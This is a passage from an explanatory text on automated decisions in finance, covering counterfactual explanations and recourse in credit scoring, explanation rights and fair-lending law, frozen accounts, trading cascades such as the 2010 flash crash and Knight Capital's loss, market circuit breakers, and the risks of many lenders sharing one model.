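Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which states how the facts would have had to differ for the result to be different. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him it would have lent to him if he had earned £45,000. This doesn't require the lender to reveal how its model works or the applicant to understand it. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

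The applicant with 531 points needs 20 more. Suppose she would gain 20 with an income of $45,000, 21 once her oldest account was seven years old, and 22 if she used only 30% of her card limit. Any of these changes would be enough, but the first helps only if she can raise her income by half, and the second means waiting five years. She can start on the third this month. With a card limit of $4,000, she would have to repay $2,200.

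Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, set out a way to search for this kind of advice. For an applicant with data x, the software looks for the change a that solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here f is the model, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of changes the applicant could make, which excludes reducing her age or holding a fraction of a credit card. The cost function measures how hard a change is, for example by how many percentiles she would have to move among all applicants. For a scorecard or another linear model, the software either finds the easiest change or proves that none exists. Repeating the search produces a list of alternatives, which a lender could print in the refusal notice.

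Ustun and colleagues also found that a technical choice can greatly affect recourse while barely changing accuracy. They trained models on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. Settings that made the model use fewer inputs had little effect on its error rate but left some people with no route to approval. Among those who still had a route, its median difficulty rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The obstacle was an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting.

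Changes that would get an applicant approved are not always good for the applicant. For one 28-year-old, the software's list of such changes included making a payment 60 to 89 days late. The advice also assumes that the model stays the same and that the applicant changes nothing else. If an applicant pays off one card and closes it, the debt on her other card becomes a larger share of her remaining limit, and her score may fall again. A lender that gives such advice could promise to approve applicants who follow it within six months.

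Lenders worry that applicants will use the advice to manipulate their scores. The applicant could borrow $2,200 from her brother, pay down the card the day before she applies, and run it up again a week later. Her score would rise although her risk had not fallen. The lender could prevent this by averaging card use over six months. The objection is serious for inputs that people can easily change without becoming safer borrowers, such as their presence on social media, but weak for regular payments or a higher income, since an applicant who follows that advice becomes a better customer.

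### A refusal over ten euros a month

The EU's highest court has ruled, in a case about a mobile phone contract, that the GDPR contains a legally binding right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that it did not.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already told her enough. She challenged that decision in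 another court, which appointed an expert. The expert advised that she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this duty, and the complexity of the model does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

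An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute.

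The ruling helps people to understand and contest a score, but it does not guarantee them advice they can use. An agency could truthfully tell a customer that she would have passed at a different age or address. If the agency claims secrecy, she also has to rely on a judge or regulator to check that its explanation is true. The ruling came more than five years after the 2019 judgment, and few customers would have persisted that long over a contract worth €120 a year.

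### Files with too little in them

A right to correct data is of little use to an applicant whose file is nearly empty. Lenders call this a thin file, and it usually means that the person has had few loans or only a few years of credit. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the effect of thin files using the credit reports of 50 million Americans. They found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, was 7% to 9% less accurate at predicting default for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. For applicants whom lenders had refused a mortgage, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

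An imprecise credit score hurts the safer borrowers in a group whose average risk is above the lender's cut-off, and benefits the riskier borrowers in a group whose average is below it. Suppose that half of a group have a 4% risk of default, half have an 18% risk, and the lender's cut-off is 10%. With a precise score, the lender accepts only the safer half. With a score that does not distinguish the two halves, everyone appears to have the average risk of 11%, and the lender refuses them all. If the riskier half had a 14% risk instead, the average would be 9% and the lender would accept everyone.

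Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap in accuracy by training a separate model for each group and by giving some groups more weight, but neither made much difference, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. Differences in the contents of credit files, such as the length of the history and the variety of loans, explained about half the gap. The researchers estimate that equally precise scores for all groups would reduce the difference in mortgage approval rates by up to half. This estimate comes from an economic model with simplifying assumptions, so it is less certain than the measured gap in accuracy. People need credit to build a credit record, so a refusal also helps to keep the applicant's file thin for the next application.

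Machine learning may still change who gains and who loses. Suppose that people whose income has changed sharply, up or down, default more often. Everyone in Group 1 has a 6% risk after a change of 10%, with rises and falls equally common. Group 2 is the same size, but half its members have had no change and have a 4% risk, while the rest are split equally between rises and falls of 20% and have a 12% risk. A linear model predicts the average risk of 7% for everybody because the effects of rises and falls cancel out. A flexible model predicts every risk correctly. This lowers the predicted risk for everyone in Group 1 and half of Group 2, but raises it for the other half of Group 2, bringing that group's average up to 8%. Fuster and colleagues use a similar example in their slides to explain why a group with more varied data can lose from a better model.

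*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), a study of American mortgages, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. The researchers' column for VoxEU adds that the disadvantage appears in the interest rates lenders would charge, while machine learning benefits disadvantaged groups in the decision whether to lend. A bank could therefore truthfully advertise that its new model approves more minority applicants, even if those applicants pay more than they would have under the old one.

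### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained online that his Apple Card had 20 times the credit limit of his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. By his account, customer service could only blame the algorithm. Apple raised her limit after his posts spread widely, but most customers cannot draw that much attention to a complaint.

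New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card. The department's 2021 report, based on data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, found no unlawful discrimination against women, either deliberate or through the effects of a neutral rule. For each complaint the department examined, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as income, debts and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that shared finances would earn them equal credit limits, but someone who only uses a spouse's card may have less credit history than the spouse who owns the account.

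The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank could give a regulator the reasons for its decisions, but it had not explained them well to its customers. A good explanation might have prevented some of the suspicion, but it could not have shown whether the bank discriminated, because that required comparing a great many decisions.

### American fair-lending rules in 2026

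Federal agencies have stopped making part of that comparison. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change, reports that Regulation B contained an "effects test" from 1977. Under this test, a lender could break the law if its practices had a disparate impact, even if it did not intend to discriminate. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to remove this standard from their rules and enforcement.

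The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a rule on 22 April 2026 stating that ECOA contains no effects test. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The FTC stopped enforcing disparate impact in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

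The new rule took effect on 21 July. It still prohibits proxies for race or sex, but only if a lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm a protected group. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* quotes the wording. A car lender that refuses more Black applicants based on its score because their credit files are thin would not break this rule, even if an equally accurate score with a smaller racial gap were available.

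The change does not cover all lending. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws remain in place, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Under federal law, a bank could therefore face a disparate-impact claim for using a model in mortgage lending but not for using the same model for credit cards.

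Courts may still strike the rule down. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that appears in other statutes. Opponents reply that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and that the Supreme Court read those words as covering effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case. Two non-profit groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026. The companies help lenders detect bias in their models, so they have expertise but also a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and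 development association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October.

The duty to give reasons for a refusal is not among the main changes. But this duty cannot replace the effects test, because each notice concerns only one applicant's file. A woman told that her credit history is too short cannot know whether the same reason excludes twice as many Black applicants as white ones.

### Frozen accounts

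A bank that freezes an account may be legally forbidden to tell the customer why. Banks use software to look for payments that suggest fraud or money laundering. If a bank suspects that a thief has stolen a customer's card, it can call her and ask. If it suspects her of laundering money, British law requires it to report her to the National Crime Agency and generally to wait for consent before it makes the payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal stops the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend this by several months. Staff commit an offence called tipping off if they reveal the report in a way that is likely to prejudice an investigation. American law also forbids banks to tell customers about such reports.

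The case for secrecy is much stronger here than in lending. Borrowers who learn what the lender looks for may start paying their bills on time, but launderers will use such information to avoid detection, by splitting their transfers into smaller amounts. However, launderers, like the future offenders in the earlier example, are rare, so most of the people the software flags may be innocent. If one customer in 1,000 launders money, and the software flags 80% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else, about 93% of the flags are wrong. Staff should clear many of these before the bank freezes anything, but a customer whose account they freeze by mistake may be unable to pay her rent. She cannot find out why it was frozen, or show that a suspicious deposit came from selling her car.

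Under European law, customers keep some protections even when information is kept secret from them. Article 23 of the GDPR allows countries to restrict the right to information only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and calls for safeguards against abuse. The Court's solution for trade secrets, which lets a judge or regulator examine evidence that the customer may not see, could work here too.

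Jayesh Shah sued HSBC for more than $300 million after it delayed his payments in 2006 and 2007 because it suspected money laundering. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the bank could be required to prove at a trial that its staff had really been suspicious. HSBC proved this in 2012 and won. The test is whether the suspicion was genuine, so an honest employee could satisfy it even if software had misled him.

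A lawsuit that takes years doesn't help someone whose rent is due on Friday. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can accept evidence in confidence, so it could review a bank's grounds without revealing them to the customer, but it would have to do so within days to help. British law also lets banks make small payments from a suspect account without first asking for consent. These payments may cover a family's food, but not a small firm's wages.

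## How automated trading turns a fault into a crash

A mistaken sale by a trading program can do wider harm than a mistakenly frozen bank account, which affects one customer. The sale changes the market price, and other traders' programs respond within a fraction of a second. If they sell too, the result can be a cascade, a chain of automated actions whose total effect is larger than the first disturbance.

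### How one fall causes another

Suppose that each 1% fall in a price triggers automatic sales, which push the price down by a further k%. This second fall triggers more sales in the same proportion, and so on. An initial fall of 1% therefore grows to a total, in per cent, of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

With k = 0.5 the price falls 2%, and with k = 0.9 it falls 10%. At k = 1 each round is as large as the one before, so the fall continues until something outside the formula, such as new buyers, stops it. Small changes in k matter most when k is high. A rise from 0.1 to 0.15 makes almost no difference, but a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total fall to 20%.

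The value of k depends on how much a falling price forces people to sell and how far their sales move the price. If a 1% fall triggers $40 million of sales, and $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, then k is 0.4 and the total fall is about 1.7%. If half the buyers leave, so that $50 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, k rises to 0.8 and the total fall to 5%.

Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, increases forced selling because lenders sell a borrower's holdings before the losses exceed the borrower's own money. Stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level, also add sales as the price falls. Sales move the price further when the order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell, contains few offers. This often happens during a crash because market makers, the firms that normally offer to buy and sell all day, withdraw to protect themselves.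 So k can rise while the price is falling.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a computerised strategy that sold stock-index futures as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose. The strategy limits a single fund's losses as long as someone else is willing to buy.

A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady estimated that these strategies covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, and that a typical one required a fund to sell a fifth of its shares after a 10% fall. The market had fallen by about 10% over the three trading days before Monday, which called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming on Monday, so they had a reason to sell first.

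The economist Richard Roll pointed out that share prices fell in October 1987 in all 23 countries he compared, most of which had little or no portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurance probably deepened the American crash, but it can hardly have caused the worldwide fall.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The standard account of the 2010 "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

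Investors were already nervous about European government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Financial Planning identifies the company as Waddell & Reed and reports that the trader picked the selling program from a pull-down menu. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

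The rule uses high trading volume as a sign that the market can absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. Suppose fast traders resell each of the program's contracts ten times within a minute. Each contract then adds 11 trades to the volume. The program sells 9% of that added volume, or 0.99 contracts, in the next minute, so each sale leads to almost one more. Without the reselling, each sale would lead to only 0.09 more.

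High-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold positions very briefly, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the program sent more sell orders as volume rose. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures price fell by about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, so a fund that tracks the same index also fell by about 3%.

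The fastest trading came just before the low. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They accounted for about half of all trading but took almost none of the contracts that investors wanted to sell. By then the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to passages quoted by Mother Jones (2010), investors with longer-term reasons to trade sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and 2:45.

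At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Its system pauses trading when the next trades would set off a run of stop orders at much lower prices. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The price of the futures then began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally bought and sold them had set their own programs to pause after unusual price movements, and some withdrew altogether. Orders to sell at any price then met the only offers to buy that were left, which market makers had placed at a penny as a formality. Other shares sold for $100,000 each. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m.

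That evening the exchanges decided to cancel all trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., which came to over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds. If a share had been trading at $40 at 2:40 p.m., a later sale at $15 was cancelled but one at $17 was not. Not knowing which trades will stand discourages buyers during a crash, because an exchange may cancel their purchase after they have resold the shares.

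### Who caused the flash crash

The selling program, the main suspected cause of the crash since the official report, can't be the whole explanation. It sold about 40,000 contracts, more than half its total, after the price had reached its low and begun to recover. The same selling rule had very different effects depending on how many buyers there were.

The role of high-frequency traders is harder to settle. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. A 2011 version concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by their response to the selling. The 2014 version still held that they contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. The version accepted for publication in 2017 emphasises that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

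These statements are compatible. A firm that buys and resells within seconds may do little harm when buyers and sellers are evenly matched. On 6 May the same behaviour raised the trading volume that the selling program responded to, and made it seem that there were more buyers than there were. Slides for *The Flash Crash* show that other traders eventually took on the excess contracts, but only at a much lower price. The findings still weaken the popular view that high-frequency traders caused the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour.

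In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders just above the market price for more than two hours, which made selling pressure look greater than it was. The CFTC alleged that this contributed to the imbalance in the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

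His guilty plea does not establish that he caused the crash. He had turned the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied the order records and argued that the large sale and the state of the market were enough to cause the crash without him. His orders may have made the order book more fragile by discouraging buyers, but he would then be one of several contributors.

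### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The 2010 crash involved programs at many firms, and most of those programs worked as their owners intended. The fault at Knight Capital, an American broker, lay within that one firm. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes it in detail, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the account.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, and did not test whether the function would still stop when an order was complete. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers,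 and nobody checked the eighth.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", the first at about 8:01. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and began to fill each one repeatedly. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run Power Peg as well.

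In about 45 minutes the router made four million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. The loss of more than $460 million nearly bankrupted Knight, which merged with a rival the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

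This loss did not require feedback from prices, because the program no longer counted the trades it had made and would have kept trading even if prices had stood still. The prices of 37 of the shares moved by more than 10%, but the mistake did not cause a general crash, perhaps partly because Knight was buying some shares while it sold others.

Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the router, so enforcing it depended on somebody noticing the breach.

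### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A decade later, a trader at Citigroup's London office made the first mistake, and the computer system stopped only part of it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how the trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, each worth about $7,700, instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

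The trader checked the size of the order but looked at only one figure, which should have been the number of units multiplied by the price. Because a data feed had failed, the system multiplied the 58 million units by a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. Hard blocks, which a trader could not override, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup had designed these screens to make a person confirm the trade, but the first let the trader accept hundreds of warnings with one click.

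The selling program was designed to spread its sales over the day, which slowed the damage, and other controls suspended many of the orders. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, 14 minutes after sending it, but the program had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

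It was a public holiday in Britain, and the team that normally monitored such orders had handed over to colleagues who usually dealt with outside clients. They were answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. Another monitoring team sent an email about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

Two simple limits would have made a large difference. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the firm had also raised the price movement that triggered a suspension of trading in a share from 5% to 15%. It did not review the new limit until after the mistake.

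The FCA fined Citigroup Global Markets £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* (The Trade) dates the failings behind the PRA's fine to between April 2018 and May 2022. Both fines were for weak controls, and neither regulator had to show that Citigroup had intended to disturb the market.

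### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Forced selling is easier to study on cryptocurrency exchanges, because some publish every trade. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a currency such as bitcoin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to control a $10,000 position. A 10% fall would wipe out his money, so the exchange sells the position after a fall of about 9%. If the price drops by 12% before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200, and somebody else must cover the missing $200.

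On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and the price of bitcoin fell by more than 14% from its high that day. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) puts the forced closures at over $19 billion in roughly a day. Amberdata, a data company, counted $9.89 billion in 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. The counts differ because they cover different exchanges and periods, so neither should be taken as exact.

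The best measurement so far suggests that k stayed well below 1 in this crash, although it looks like a case in which k came close to 1. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, studied Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes each forced sale. He calculated k as described earlier, multiplying the price impact of each dollar sold by the dollars of forced sales that a given fall produced. He found that k was 0.195 in the first half hour of the crash and lower at other times. A k of 0.195 would turn a 1% fall into a 1.24% fall.

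A second calculation compared $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour with a total of $733 million and gave an amplification of 1.14. It is less convincing because it treats all the sales in the first half hour as the initial shock. If one sale triggered another within seconds, many of those sales were already part of the chain reaction.

Both results also cover only one exchange. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance, a larger exchange, and cause forced sales there. Those sales can then lower the price on Hyperliquid. Garcia Seuma accepts that the whole market may have amplified the shock more than Hyperliquid did. He wrote the preprint alone, and nobody has yet made the same measurement across several exchanges.

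Hyperliquid's rules probably kept k low. A pool of money run by the exchange took over many failing positions without selling them in the open market. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales. If this explanation is right, k should be higher on exchanges without such a pool.

When such resources run out, exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes as reducing the positions of otherwise solvent traders. The exchange closes profitable positions on the other side of the market to cover the losers' debts. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra, who works for the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, estimates that Hyperliquid's method took $45 million to $52 million more from profitable traders than necessary.

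Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange and avoids a forced sale into a falling market, but it can create new risks for the traders it affects. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall, so its gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, the fund stands to lose from any further fall and may sell its bitcoin, which could add to the selling elsewhere.

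### Safeguards and what they miss

American brokers must have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it is obviously wrong or would exceed a set amount of capital. These checks work well against a single huge order, but a firm that applies them only to one order at a time can miss a large total, as both cases above show. Knight's router sent millions of small orders, and Citigroup's limit of $2 billion on each order let through 291 orders averaging about $670 million. A firm therefore also needs a limit on the total, and the check must still work when a data feed fails. One warning shown to the Citigroup trader stated only that the total value could not be calculated.

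Price bands block trades at prices too far from the recent average. The SEC and the exchanges began planning pauses in the trading of individual shares within weeks of the 2010 crash, and bands later replaced them. For the shares of large American companies, the band is normally 5% above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The bands prevent sales at a penny, but a share can fall steadily by 20% over an hour without touching its band, because the average falls too.

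Pausing trading in one share can also make others harder to price. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 pauses on 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, and market makers who could not trade some of those shares were less willing to buy the fund. Several funds fell much further than the shares they held.

Market-wide halts stop trading in all shares. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. In May 2010 the rule required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell by a little over 9% at its lowest, so there was no market-wide halt.

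A kill switch cancels a program's orders and disconnects it from the market. Knight had no clear procedure for deciding when to disconnect its router, and its staff could not tell quickly where the unwanted shares were coming from. At Citigroup, the trader noticed at 9:07 that the firm's position was wrong but needed several attempts to cancel the order. A switch that triggers automatically when losses reach a set limit avoids these delays. Neither a manual nor an automatic switch gets rid of what the program has already bought, so Knight would still have had to sell its unwanted shares.

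Automatic switches can also harm everyone else in the market. A market maker that disconnects after losing $1 million protects itself but removes an offer to buy from a falling market. If 20 market makers have similar limits, they may all leave within the same minute, and k rises when sellers most need buyers. This happened on a smaller scale in 2010, when firms' safety limits took them out of the market for individual shares. Regulators therefore have to consider how a kill switch affects the rest of the market as well as how well it protects its owner.

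### Whether halts calm a market

A halt gives people time to check for mistakes, find money to repay lenders and decide whether a low price is a bargain. But the prospect of a halt may also speed up selling, which is called the magnet effect. A trader who has to sell today and expects a halt at a 7% fall will try to sell when the fall reaches 6%, which makes the halt more likely. In a mathematical model by Hui Chen and colleagues, having a halt rule makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

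The five-second pause of 2010 is the most cited success. CME Group, which runs the exchange, points out that the futures stopped falling at that moment while shares, which had no such pause, continued to fall. The timing suggests that the pause worked, but CME has an interest in crediting its own system, and some recovery was likely anyway after such an extreme fall. CFTC staff data reported by FIA, a futures-industry association, show that the gap between offers to buy and sell soon returned to normal after the pause, but the number of waiting orders remained much lower. The pause may have stopped the chain of sales without bringing back most of the buyers.

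In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January, shares reached the second limit within about two minutes of reopening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Worries about the economy and the currency would have caused some selling anyway. But the two limits were only two percentage points apart, so investors had an obvious reason to sell quickly once trading resumed, before the market closed.

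American markets reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found that the halts had worked as intended, and saw no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped. But its members helped to run the system they were judging, and four halts in one month are a small sample. Still, the wider gap between the American limits gave buyers more opportunity to return before the next halt.

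Trading halts are harder to arrange for cryptocurrencies, which trade day and night on many exchanges in different countries. If one exchange stopped trading during a crash, its customers could sell elsewhere, and borrowers whose positions it had frozen might have to sell other assets to raise money. Stop orders can't replace a halt, the law firm Seward & Kissel warns, because there may be no buyers once market makers have left the market.

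## Many institutions relying on the same models

Institutions that rely on the same model, or on very similar ones, can fail together without affecting one another. Researchers call this monoculture, after the planting of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. It differs from a cascade, in which one firm's action sets off the next. If five lenders buy a score that overestimates the risk of lending to seasonal workers, all five may refuse the same waiter without knowing one another's decisions.

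A trading halt can interrupt a cascade, but stopping one of the five lenders would not help the waiter, because the other four would still refuse him.

### Refused by every lender

Suppose that each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the lenders share a model and so make the same errors, the chance is one in ten. The table shows what happens to 100,000 good applicants who each apply to all five.

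| | Independent errors | Separate models, same credit files | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People refused at least once | 40,951 | 26,556 | 10,000 |
| People refused by all five | 1 | 1,074 | 10,000 |

In the middle column, one good applicant in ten has a thin or misleading credit file. Each lender refuses 64% of these applicants and 4% of the others, so it again refuses 10% overall. More than a thousand people then fail to get a loan from any of the five lenders, although no two lenders use the same model.

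Each lender makes 10,000 wrongful refusals in all three cases, so no lender could detect the difference from its own error rate. A shared model reduces the number of people who are wrongly refused at least once, but applying elsewhere, usually the quickest form of recourse, does not help those people.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, measures this effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. In the table, this ratio is 1 for independent errors, about 1,074 for shared files and 10,000 for a shared model. The researchers trained models on standard fairness data sets and found that sharing training data reliably made the models fail more of the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for social groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.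 Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in commercial systems, such as those that recognise speech or images. Every system failed on some of the same cases. When one system improved, it did so mainly on cases that another system already got right. Neither study followed real borrowers from lender to lender, so nobody knows how many people are wrongly refused by every lender.

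A model may refuse someone a loan for an arbitrary reason, such as a quirk in its training data that has nothing to do with repayment. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one firm is not normally a moral concern. They argue that it becomes one when the same algorithm, or several algorithms built from the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities without a good enough reason.

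On this view, five lenders do not wrong an applicant by refusing a loan she plainly cannot afford. Human lenders with a common prejudice also excluded the same people everywhere, but this does not count against the view, since it shows only that the wrong existed before the software.

### When a more accurate model lowers overall quality

Lenders may share a model because it is better, but the total number of errors is a poor measure of the harm. One refusal may take up an applicant's afternoon, while five may leave her without the car she needs for work. If a shared model wrongly refused only 2% of good applicants, the wrongful refusals in the table would fall from 50,000 to 10,000. All five lenders would still refuse the same 2,000 people, compared with the one person they all refuse when their errors are independent.

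Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that even a more accurate model does not always improve decisions overall. In their basic setup, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own assessor or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

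Suppose there are three candidates, one worth 100 to either firm and two worth nothing. A firm's own assessor ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the good candidate first 68% of the time, second 17% and third 15%. The table gives a firm's average gain.

| | Rival uses its own assessor | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
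| Firm uses its own assessor | 44.0 | 41.2 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 49.3 | 42.5 |

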